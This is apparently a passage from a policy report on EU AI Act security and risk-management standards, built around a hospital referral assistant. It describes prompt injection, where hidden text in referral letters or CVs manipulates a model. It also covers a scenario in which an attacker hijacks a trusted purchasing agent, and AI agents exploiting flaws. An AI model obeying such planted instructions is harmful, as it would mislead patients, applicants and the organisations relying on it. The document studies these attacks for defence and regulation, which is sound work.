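In May 2026 the standards bodies released prEN 18282, the draft that supports Article 15(5), for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Anyone can read its introduction, table of contents and many of its definitions for free. Reading the requirements means buying the draft, which costs from €149.80 in Germany, according to the German standards body's page for it, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

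The draft covers only AI-specific security problems and leaves conventional security to other standards. For example, it would not cover the stolen credential that Cline failed to cancel, but it would cover the hidden instruction that may have exposed the credential.

Its clauses follow a sequence, which a provider could apply to a hospital assistant that reads referral letters roughly like this:

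1. Determine the circumstances. The assistant reads letters from hundreds of outside practices and can book appointments.
2. Identify vulnerabilities. The model may follow instructions hidden in a letter.
3. Identify threats. A patient might hide text in a letter to get an earlier appointment.
4. Determine the risks. The provider estimates how likely this is and how much harm it could do.
5. Select and implement measures.
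6. Test the system, and test again when events in its life cycle require it.
7. Document all of this, including what the hospital needs to know to use the assistant safely.

The fourth step depends on whose losses count. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as potential "loss or disruption" from an incident, and a note to that definition refers to harm "to an organization". When hidden text lifts a weak candidate above a better one, the employer may lose very little, but the better candidate loses the chance of an interview. The draft also has a separate definition of risk, taken from the AI Act, that is not limited to organisations, and the draft's introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that used only the cybersecurity definition could still underrate the attack that matters most in recruitment.

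For the fifth step, measures under Article 15(5) should, where appropriate, prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The draft has a clause on each of the five attack types in the Act and divides each clause under these five headings. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from the draft.

| Kind of measure | Example for the hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Convert each letter to an image, so that the model receives only what a person would see |
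| Detect | Scan letters for planted instructions |
| Respond | Suspend the assistant and pass its letters to staff |
| Resolve | Correct the affected records and close the route the attacker used |
| Control | Give the assistant no power to prescribe drugs or send emails |

The draft defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. David C recommends something similar for language models. The fourth kind of measure is the hardest to achieve against prompt injection, because the provider can close one attack route but cannot remove the cause. Most of the protection therefore has to come from limiting what a hijacked assistant can do.

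The draft also covers organisational measures, such as staff procedures, although Article 15(5) mentions only technical ones. However, the draft's annex on organisational controls contains recommendations, not requirements.

### Prompt injection and acceptance criteria

Unlike the AI Act, the draft names prompt injection and defines its direct and indirect forms. This is an improvement, because a provider working through the draft could hardly forget to test for hidden instructions.

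The definitions also show why the Act's list was a poor fit. The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation", and a hidden paragraph telling a model to recommend a candidate is not obviously small. "Model evasion", which appears in the same clause as adversarial attacks, has a broader definition that covers any attack that can alter a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. Indirect prompt injection easily fits this broader definition.

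Clause 10.6 covers threats to generative AI models, including large language models. It has no sub-clauses for the five kinds of measure and is at most about a page and a half long. Clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, shares a single page with all or part of four other clauses or sub-clauses. That leaves little room for separate thresholds for medicine, recruitment and credit, though a short clause can still be demanding.

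The testing clause covers several subjects that determine whether a success rate is meaningful. Its headings include the attacker's assumed knowledge, the choice of relevant attacks, and red-team testing, in which people try to break the system as an attacker would.

How much risk may remain is partly a matter for another draft, prEN 18228 on risk management. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), that draft contains methods for deciding whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk. A provider will need both the risk management standard and the security standard, because the security draft deliberately does not set up its own risk management system.

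### Justified alternatives and unavoidable risk

The introduction to prEN 18282 lists four principles for interpreting the draft standard. Principle 3 states that security techniques for AI are not equally mature for every type of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use alternative measures if it can justify them in its technical documentation.

This flexibility is sensible when the alternative works. A provider that cannot make its model ignore commands in a CV might have a separate copy of the model read each CV and return only a fixed set of details. A careless provider might just add a line to the system prompt telling the model to ignore such commands, and justify this as the best it could afford. The principle requires a justification in both cases but sets no standard for it. "Not reasonably attainable" could mean either that nobody has invented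 a technique or that the provider finds the existing one too expensive.

According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. If those criteria also apply to alternatives, the careless provider should fail. Otherwise, principle 3 could let providers get around the standard. The risk is greater because the AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most listed uses, including recruitment and credit, so people outside the company might not read the justification until an authority asks for it.

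The Joint Research Centre expected providers of the newest technology to prove compliance without help from a standard. Principle 3 also complicates this conclusion, because such a provider might claim to have followed the standard by using an alternative measure, and so claim the presumption. An authority would then have to show that the provider had not complied, although the burden of proof should have been on the provider.

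According to principle 4, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. The draft therefore aims for "appropriate cybersecurity resilience", not a guarantee against every attack. This supports the relative reading of Article 15, on which a system complies if it is resilient enough for its use. Holding AI to a stricter rule than other software would be unreasonable. But the principle does not settle whether a particular system's remaining risk is small enough, so a provider whose agent obeys one in five planted commands cannot defend that rate by saying that perfect security is impossible.

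Principle 4 also requires mitigation to be "evidence-based" and in line with the state of the art. A technique may meet only one of these requirements, since it can be generally accepted with little evidence that it works for a new use, or have good evidence behind it without being generally accepted. A standard that gave priority to evidence would work better for language models, because it would allow well-tested new controls and rule out familiar ones that fail.

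### The choice between a strict and a lenient standard

A strict standard would set results that a system has to achieve, such as a maximum success rate for attacks by testers who adapt to its defences. The argument for it is that if following a standard creates a presumption of compliance, and so moves the burden of proof to the authorities, only systems that have been shown to withstand attack should get that advantage. A fixed result is also harder to satisfy with paperwork, and it gives providers a reason to choose safer designs.

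A strict standard risks excluding a whole technology. If it required a model never to follow instructions in outside text, no current language model could pass, even in a system where a hijacked model could do no harm. Numerical limits also go out of date. Claude Opus 5 would have met a 5% limit in programming tasks until Gray Swan trained a better attacker, and would then have far exceeded it, although the model had not changed.

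A lenient standard would require the provider to follow a sound process of looking for vulnerabilities, choosing measures, testing them and keeping records, but not to reach a fixed result. Such a standard can cover both a tumour detector and a CV tool, and it does not need rewriting whenever someone invents a new attack. Requiring providers to look for vulnerabilities also means they will find more of them.

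But a provider could identify prompt injection, test for it, record a high attack success rate, add the best available filter, document every step, and still release a product with a serious weakness. Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, warned that certificates based on insufficiently detailed cybersecurity requirements would never give users reason to trust AI systems. She wrote before the draft existed, and it addresses some of her concerns. For instance, she criticised the Act for neglecting attacks that copy a model by observing its answers, and the draft counts these as confidentiality attacks. Her complaint about vagueness stands until the draft's acceptance criteria specify how much security is enough.

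A security standard can strictly limit what an attacker may achieve while letting the provider choose how to prevent it. For example, it could require that no text from an outsider can make a system prescribe a drug or send out a patient's records without an independent check. That rule would exclude a hospital assistant with free access to every tool, but not one that only fills in a restricted form. Testers could check compliance by examining permissions and trying to get around them, and a better attacking model would be less likely to overturn the result.

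This solution does not work for false information. No permission setting can stop a hijacked model from leaving an allergy out of a summary, and human checking has an uncertain failure rate. For tasks like that, a standard must still either set a limit on errors under attack or leave the decision to the provider.

### Whether the drafts keep up with agents

Neither the AI Act nor the draft standards use "agent" as a separate category. Nannini and colleagues consider this deliberate, because lawmakers wanted rules that would survive changes in technology. But they report that a study by The Future Society, a non-profit, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". In October 2025, a European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery raised similar concerns about existing oversight of agents.

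The timing of prEN 18282 supports the critics. Nannini and colleagues found that a major survey of attacks on agents and OWASP's list of the main threats to agents both came out after the standard's drafting cycle. The working documents of January 2026 did not yet reflect either publication. At that point, the EU's AI Office had also not published guidance specifically on agents.

Nannini and colleagues are less pessimistic themselves. They note that the draft treats open-ended code execution as a risk, and they argue that any standard for Article 15 must logically address an agent's privileges. Their argument shows what a good standard would contain, but a provider needs actual instructions. The table of contents released in May has no clause devoted to agents, tools or permissions. The clauses on circumstances and impact limitation could cover all three, but a provider would have to infer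 that.

### Baselines from ETSI and NIST

ETSI, a European body best known for telecommunications standards, has published a baseline for securing AI, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to retirement and apply to AI generally, not only to high-risk uses. Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* quotes ETSI committee chair Scott Cadzow as saying that the standard lets organisations have "full confidence" in resilient AI systems. Principle 4 of prEN 18282 is more realistic than that claim. ETSI's baseline is useful for a hospital that wants its suppliers to follow a common set of good practices, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

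In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a series of "overlays", which select controls from its long-established catalogue of security controls for information systems and adapt them to AI. The proposal covered generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Treating agents separately is an advantage over prEN 18282, because an agent's permissions and connections matter as much as its model. The overlays also build on controls that security staff already use, such as access restrictions. But a catalogue of controls does not establish that a chosen set is enough for a particular hospital, and NIST's work has no legal effect under the AI Act.

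### Missed deadlines and the first harmonised standard

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the AI Act standards to be delivered by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025. The bodies told Euronews they needed more time to reflect the state of the art and reach consensus. Both are good reasons, but accepted practice also changes while a committee is trying to describe it.

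In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed on emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, the formal vote that normally follows could be skipped, and comments would be held for the next version. The security draft was very probably one of the six, since Nannini and colleagues list exactly six main drafts that had not reached enquiry by early 2026. Even a correct objection that the draft neglects agents might therefore not change the first edition, though the standards bodies promised to start on the next version immediately after publication.

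ETUC reports that prEN 18286, the draft on quality management, failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed it as published by July. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal. This was the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. It covers how a provider organises its work and does not establish that any particular system can withstand an attack.

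The security draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule. The comment period in Germany ended on 15 July. The standards bodies do not appear to have announced the enquiry's result, and in October the European Parliament still listed every AI Act standard except the one on quality management as under development. iTeh, a company that sells standards, lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, which would miss the target of late 2026.

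The security standard would bring the presumption of compliance only once it is published and the Commission cites it. The quality management standard was cited almost nine months after its enquiry ended. At the same pace, the security standard would become a harmonised standard around April 2027, about eight months before the rules for listed uses begin. If it fails or arrives too late, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", a procedure Casarosa criticises for involving even less outside participation.

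Until one of these documents takes effect, the Joint Research Centre's conclusion about the newest technologies applies to everyone. The bank with a simple credit-scoring model and the power company with an autonomous agent must both work out for themselves what Article 15 requires, although the bank has far more accepted practice to draw on.

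## When the remaining risk is acceptable

A provider can follow every step of a good security standard and still have some risk left, and somebody then has to decide whether to accept it. The last premise of the case against deployment is that nobody should deploy a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable. This premise is hard to apply when the size of that risk depends on what attackers choose to do.

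### What Article 9 requires

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all controls are in place. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A provider can therefore lower residual risk by making attacks fail more often or by making successful attacks less damaging.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", add controls for risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For an AI assistant that reads a hospital's referral letters, removing the model's access to email is a design measure, scanning letters for planted instructions is a control, and warning the hospital that hidden text may falsify a form is information.

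The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable". Even a provider that has done everything feasible to reduce risk cannot lawfully sell the system if too much risk remains. The overall check matters because small risks add up. If a system has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

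The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk and does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system, though an authority may later disagree. The provider has a financial interest in finding the risk acceptable, because it pays for extra controls and loses sales while it delays release, but patients and job applicants suffer most of the harm if it judges wrongly.

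Article 9 limits the provider's freedom in two ways. The provider must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, so it cannot measure a 5% attack success rate and then set the limit at 5%. It could still choose a generous limit at the start, although the limit must suit the system's purpose. The provider must also review the risks throughout the system's life, using data gathered after sale, so a risk that was acceptable at first may later become unacceptable.

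Article 9 covers only risks that the provider may reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. For most systems, this includes prompt injection, even if nobody can remove it from the model, because the provider can usually mitigate the risk by taking away a tool or restricting the model's answers. The argument for an exemption is a little stronger for false statements in a free-text summary, which are harder to prevent, but the security duty in Article 15 would still apply.

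It is also unclear how much a provider must spend. The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this criterion unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and preferred a standard of reasonableness. Lawmakers replaced the phrase with "technically feasible", which does not mention cost either, and did not adopt the Parliament's proposal to write reasonableness into the same paragraph. Legal scholars still disagree about whether a provider may weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit. "Technically feasible" must mean feasible for a system that still does its job, because it is always technically feasible to remove the risk by disconnecting the assistant.

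### The draft risk-management standard

The Act leaves the details to a risk management standard, prEN 18228, which CEN-CENELEC released for comment in May 2026 as *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but its scope states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Unless the final version changes, the standard will therefore set no number for acceptable risk, just as the Act sets none. The German comment period closed only on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

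According to its published table of contents, the draft makes management responsible for the policy behind the criteria and has separate processes for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk. One annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Another covers objective evidence, which the draft defines as data supporting the existence or truth of something, so a provider's confidence in its own product would not count. Both annexes are informative, which means they contain guidance and not requirements.

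The draft is better than its cybersecurity counterpart in one respect, which is that it covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not risks to organisations. A rejected job applicant's loss therefore counts even if the employer loses nothing. Nannini and colleagues add that the draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying its risks, which should make it harder to assess an agent as if it were a chatbot.

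An objective criterion may still be lenient. "No more than 50 falsified forms a year" is objective because anyone with the right data can check whether it is met. Whether 50 is too many is a different kind of question, which people answer in several ways.

### Four tests of acceptability

A fixed threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk, whatever the cost of reducing it. A bank could refuse any document reader that copies a false figure from more than one hostile document in 1,000. Inspectors can easily check whether a system meets the threshold, but somebody has to justify the number.

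British safety law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, a test known as ALARP. They must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. For example, if an engineer could approve each change a power company's agent proposes in a few minutes, and this could prevent a blackout, the company must require approval even if the agent has an excellent record. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk to this test, as well as to precaution and proportionality. ALARP has the advantage of becoming stricter as better safeguards appear. On its own, though, it would allow a terrible risk that nobody could afford to reduce, so it needs an upper limit on risk.

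A third test is whether the system is no worse than the person or older system it replaces. An employer might accept a CV tool that loses some good candidates to errors and hidden text if tired recruiters lost as many. This test is fair to the new technology, but it is easier to pass for employers whose existing process is poor. It can also mislead if the old process made scattered mistakes and the new one could repeat the same mistake thousands of times in a day.

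The last test is whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Drug regulators apply it when they approve a medicine with serious side effects for a fatal disease. A hospital could accept some falsified forms if its assistant got cancer patients treated sooner. The comparison is imperfect because a patient who takes a drug receives its benefits as well as its side effects, while a patient moved down the waiting list because of a forged letter may get no benefit.

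These tests can give different results for the same system. Suppose attackers falsify 20 of the forms a referral assistant fills in each year, while the clerks it replaces were deceived 30 times a year. The assistant also gets 400 seriously ill patients to a specialist sooner. For £40,000 a year, clinicians could read enough extra letters to cut the falsified forms to 10.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
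|---|---|---|
| At most 5 falsified forms a year | Reject | Even the extra reading leaves 10 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Accept only with the extra reading | £4,000 per form is not grossly excessive if a false form can delay cancer treatment |
| No worse than the clerks | Accept | 20 is fewer than 30 |
| Benefits against harms | Probably accept | 400 patients gain, though other patients bear the harm |

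A provider that chooses its test after seeing these results can choose one it passes. It should therefore commit to a test in advance, as Article 9 requires for thresholds.

Article 9 names none of the four tests, but its wording rules out relying on the third alone, because a provider whose system does better than the clerks must still reduce risk as far as is technically feasible. The most sensible approach is to combine the tests. The provider would set a fixed limit for outcomes that no benefit could justify, such as a stranger's letter causing the hospital to issue an opioid prescription. It would then reduce the other risks as far as it can, and use the comparison with clerks and the expected benefits to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

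### Why attacks differ from random failures

All four tests require an estimate of how often harm will occur. Engineers can often estimate random failures, such as a worn part breaking, from past experience. Past experience is a less reliable guide to attacks because attackers deliberately look for a system's weaknesses.

Suppose the assistant misreads an unusual page layout that appears by chance in one letter in a million. A hospital that receives 100,000 letters a year would see this error about once in ten years, but an attacker who discovers the layout can use it in every letter they send. The rarity of a weakness in ordinary data is therefore almost no guide to how often someone will exploit it.

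Duplicate checks may also protect less against attackers than against random errors. If two independent checks each miss 1% of random errors, both will miss only one in 10,000 of those errors. But if both checks are copies of one model, text that fools the first will probably fool the second, so an attacker may succeed almost as often as against a single check. In cancer-image experiments by Clusmann and colleagues, adding a second copy mostly failed to help.

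Engineers usually fix random faults they notice, making them less common, but an attack that works becomes more common until somebody stops it, because attackers repeat it and tell others. An attack can also simultaneously hit every hospital that uses the same assistant.

The likelihood of an attack also depends on the harm it could do. If a hospital lets its AI assistant prescribe opioids, a successful attack becomes more dangerous, and more people have a reason to attempt one. A provider that multiplies the new harm by the old number of attacks will underestimate the risk.

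### A worked example

If an assistant reads 100,000 outside documents a year, and ten of them contain attacks that each have a 2% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The chance of at least one in a given year is about 18%.

Then word spreads that the attack works, and 5,000 hostile documents arrive in a year. The expected number of successful attacks is now 5,000 × 0.02 = 100. A laboratory would still measure a 2% success rate because the model hasn't changed, but the hospital should expect 500 times as many successful attacks.

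Whether either number is acceptable depends on what each success does. The costs in this table are invented too.

| Harm from a successful attack | 10 hostile documents | 5,000 hostile documents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff spend £50 correcting a booking | £10 a year | £5,000 a year |
| A leak of records costs £10,000 | £2,000 a year | £1 million a year |
| One success in 100 kills a patient | One death in 500 years | One death a year |

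The hospital could accept the risk in the first row even in a bad year. It might accept the risk in the third row if it knew that only ten hostile documents would arrive, but it can't know that.

A more robust model would help, but to keep the expected number of successful attacks at 0.2 with 5,000 hostile documents, the success rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.004%, or one attack in 25,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 75,000 independent attacks with no successes, many more than developers have published. If the hospital instead removes the assistant's ability to prescribe or send records, an attack can only disrupt a booking. This moves the hospital to the first row without requiring it to predict how many attackers there will be.

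The average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If each hostile document independently has a 2% chance of succeeding, the yearly total will usually be between 80 and 120. If all 5,000 attackers instead copy one template, and there is a 2% chance that this template works every time, the expected number is still 100, but the hospital has a 98% chance of no successes and a 2% chance of 5,000. A hospital that could correct 100 records over a year might be unable to cope with 5,000. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes.

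Fast detection limits that worst case. If the hostile documents arrive evenly through the year and staff suspend the assistant within a week of the first one, about 96 will get through. The hospital should therefore include detection speed in its estimate of residual risk, and measure that speed with harmless test letters.

### Evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper

The increase from ten hostile documents to 5,000 is hypothetical, but recent evidence suggests that attackers can now increase their efforts quickly. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reports "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. Only two months earlier, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) had reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that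 nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

The attackers combine software that security teams developed to test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC finds that these tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures instantly and cost little to run at scale. In Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target to an AI agent and asked for a way in, without explaining how to find one. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw.

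These attacks used AI against ordinary software and were not prompt injections against AI systems. The NCSC also stresses that none of the weaknesses were new, so the evidence supports the worked example only indirectly. But a program that can search a hospital's network for flaws can also write and send thousands of letters, and Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, has learned to write better injections. It is therefore optimistic for a provider to assume that hostile documents will stay as rare as they are today.

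The NCSC is somewhat reassured that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. A program that probes every server, for example, leaves obvious traces. The NCSC's point offers little reassurance about referral letters, because a hostile letter can look like any other.

### Uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk

If nobody can predict the number of attacks, a hospital needs a rule that does not depend on it. David C of the NCSC suggests that a system may be a poor use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He suggests measuring the impact of prompt injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model can call.

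This amounts to setting the success rate in the worked example to 100%. The hospital lists everything its assistant's account can do and imagines a hostile stranger logged in to it. If the stranger could prescribe opioids, the hospital should remove that power, require a dependable check before any prescription goes through, or use something other than a language model. If the stranger could only add patients to a waiting list, the hospital can then consider how often that would happen.

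The rule would be too strict if it applied to every kind of harm, because people accept unlikely losses all the time and many mistakes are easy to reverse. It works best for severe and irreversible harm, where a wrong guess about attackers would do the most damage. David C's wording allows for this, since he says only that such a use "may" be a poor one.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also advises organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to consider lower-risk solutions, including dropping a low-value process.

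This advice is not binding. Taken literally, it would keep agents out of most uses that the AI Act calls high-risk, even where strong controls limited what an attacker could do. That is a reasonable default for an organisation that cannot test such controls, but too broad as a permanent rule. The advice also doesn't apply in the same way to a model that has no tools and only fills in a restricted form, because it is not an agent.

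The guidance is more persuasive about how risk grows after deployment. In one of its scenarios, a company ends up with much more risk than it first accepted. It gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually begin to rely on the purchasing agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

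### The cost of waiting

Refusing a system can also hurt people. If the referral assistant would get 400 seriously ill patients to a specialist sooner each year, a two-year delay means 800 such patients wait longer. These patients are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the appointments the system would have arranged. Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious, because they will face public anger if they approve a harmful system but probably not if they delay a useful one.

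This objection is strongest when the benefit depends on the dangerous feature, but often it doesn't. The assistant speeds up care mainly by sorting letters, which it can do without the power to prescribe, so the hospital can have much of the benefit while it waits for evidence about prescribing. Where only the full agent would help, the hospital should consider both the patients harmed by delay and those an attack might harm.

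Caution can also leave insecure older systems running. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reports a speech in which Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned that attackers can now exploit on a huge scale vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap". Developers have known for years how to prevent flaws like the one in Argentina. It would be unfair to reject a new system for being imperfect while ignoring an old one that an attacker can enter in 90 minutes.

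An AI assistant rarely replaces the old system. It usually connects to the same patient database, so the hospital keeps the old weaknesses and gives attackers another way in. The NCSC says that established good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, whereas no established practice removes prompt injection. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore protect its patients better by repairing the database first. If the new system would let the hospital switch off the old one, the hospital should compare the two directly.

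The last argument against waiting is that people can learn how a system performs in the field only by using it there. Laboratory tests cannot show how many criminals will try to attack a referral assistant or how carefully tired clinicians will check its work, so regulators who require field evidence before allowing any use will never get that evidence.

A hospital can gather some of this evidence safely by running the assistant beside its clerks for a few months without acting on the output. Article 9 expressly allows testing in real-world conditions. The trial would show how accurate the assistant is and how it handles planted test letters. It would show less about how criminals would attack the assistant, because they gain nothing by attacking a system whose output isn't used. To learn that, the hospital would eventually have to let the assistant take a few reversible actions, and agree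 beforehand on the conditions for stopping the trial.

The history of SQL injection shows what can happen without such limits. David C recalls that by about 2010 databases were a core part of many websites, but few of those sites had dealt with the risk. The industry learned only after a decade of break-ins and leaks that harmed its users. If hospitals went through a similar decade with language models, they might learn only what they could have worked out beforehand by asking what a hostile stranger could do with the assistant's account.

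## How regulators decide that a technology is not yet fit

A hospital can decide whether to accept a risk to its own patients, but a regulator decides for every hospital, usually knowing less about how each will use the product. The regulator can require proof before a sale, allow a limited trial, forbid a use, or intervene after something goes wrong, and its choice determines who has to prove what.

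### Readiness as a relation

Readiness depends on the use and the controls as well as the technology, so nobody can say whether language models in general are ready for medicine. A model could be acceptable in a hospital if it only fills in a restricted form from referral letters, but not if it can prescribe opioids. Better controls can also make an unacceptable use acceptable. In Anthropic's browser tests, safeguards protected even a model that was easy to hijack without them.

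On this view, a technology is unfit for a use if no available set of controls makes the remaining risk acceptable. It is "not yet fit" if someone might still develop such controls.

A rival view is that some technologies are unfit regardless of how they are used. The EU banned asbestos instead of judging each building that contained it, because no practical precautions made it safe enough. A general rule like this is easy to enforce, and companies can't avoid it by cleverly wording their product's stated purpose. It also suits a weakness that every copy of a product shares, as all standard language models share a vulnerability to prompt injection.

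The asbestos ban is a judgement about uses and controls, based on the finding that precautions failed in nearly every use. That finding does not apply to language models, because in some uses an attacker who hijacks the model gains almost nothing. A narrower rule, such as one that forbids language models to decide when a reactor shuts down, is much easier to defend than a general ban. A regulator can reasonably pass judgement on a technology if it names the function it is judging and will reconsider when controls improve.

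### What technology readiness levels measure

Engineers rate a technology's maturity using technology readiness levels, which NASA devised in the 1970s and the EU uses in research funding. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated the technology in a realistic environment, and at level 9 it works in actual operation. A chatbot with a billion users would reasonably be rated level 9.

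The scale rates maturity, meaning how far a technology has come from idea to working product. A product that works well in normal operation can still fail under the unusual conditions an attacker looks for. Websites open to SQL injection served customers for years, and Microsoft 365 Copilot was already on sale when researchers found the EchoLeak flaw.

A technology also tends to keep its level once reached, but its resistance to attack can fall sharply even if the product doesn't change, as Claude Opus 5's did in programming tests when Gray Swan trained a better attacker. A high level is therefore no reason to approve a technology, though a regulator can still use a low one as a reason to refuse, for instance when a provider relies on a control that has worked only in a laboratory.

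### Who must prove what, and when

Regulators have several instruments, and they differ mainly in who carries the burden of proof and at what point.

| Instrument | Who must prove what | When | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider satisfies itself that the system complies | Before sale | CV-ranking tools under the AI Act |
| Third-party assessment | The provider convinces an outside body | Before sale | Diagnostic software under the AI Act |
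| Official approval | The manufacturer convinces a public authority | Before sale | IDx-DR, a detector of diabetic eye disease, in the US |
| Regulatory sandbox | The provider gathers evidence under supervision | During a limited trial | Britain's AI Airlock for medical devices |
| Staged permission | The company earns each reduction in oversight | During use | Utah's prescribing pilots |
| Ban | Lawmakers justify one rule for everyone | Before use | "Nudification" apps in the EU |
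| Withdrawal | An authority shows a breach or a danger | After sale | ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 |

Nannini and colleagues expect most providers to assess their own systems for the AI Act's listed uses, because among those uses the Act requires an outside assessor only for biometric systems. Self-assessment is quick and cheap, and the provider knows the system best. But a provider has little reason to look hard for attacks that would delay its own product, and current industry practice is not encouraging. Nannini and colleagues cite an index of 30 AI agents on the market, in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation. Developers had no duty to publish either, so some may have done more than they disclosed.

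An outside assessor removes part of that conflict of interest, though the provider usually pays the assessor. There may also be too few assessors. In early 2026, none had yet been formally designated under the AI Act.

Official approval requires a public authority to review the evidence. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist interpreting them, after its manufacturer tested it on 900 patients. A trial like that measures accuracy on patients who want a correct diagnosis, so it provides little evidence about resistance to attackers. This is one reason the later security duties for connected devices matter. Approval also applies to a particular version, and a product built on a language model may get a new model several times a year.

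In a regulatory sandbox, a provider tries out a system under an authority's supervision. The AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes and protects a provider from fines under the Act if it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, although the provider remains liable for any damage. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for constant experiment and regulatory learning, and argues that this makes the regulatory environment less stable. That instability is a burden for companies, but a regime that kept regulators from learning would be worse for a technology whose known weaknesses change every few months.

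A ban, by contrast, gives individual providers no chance to prove that their systems are fit for use. The European Commission lists nine practices that the AI Act prohibits, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and, from December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers banned all nine because of what they do to people, not because attackers could hijack them, so the Act sets no precedent for banning a use on security grounds.

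Withdrawal puts the burden on the authority and comes after the public has been exposed. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT, citing a leak among other privacy concerns. OpenAI restored the service about a month later after making changes. Withdrawal would be harder for a hospital that had replaced its clerks with an AI assistant, because it would need the clerks back the same day. A regulator that plans to rely on withdrawal should therefore make sure users keep another way of doing the work.

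A single check before sale is not enough for a language model, because a stronger attack may appear a week later. The regulator needs some evidence before granting permission, and the power to narrow or withdraw that permission later.

### Utah's staged permission

Utah runs a supervised trial and widens permission in stages. In October 2026 it added three pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

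The acne pilot goes furthest, because the AI starts a treatment instead of renewing one that a doctor chose. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the company Nolla Health's first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

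The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company's permission to 12 months from launch and to what its proposal and safety protocol describe. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive. The agreement states that it is not an "endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI, and Utah is still testing whether the system is ready.

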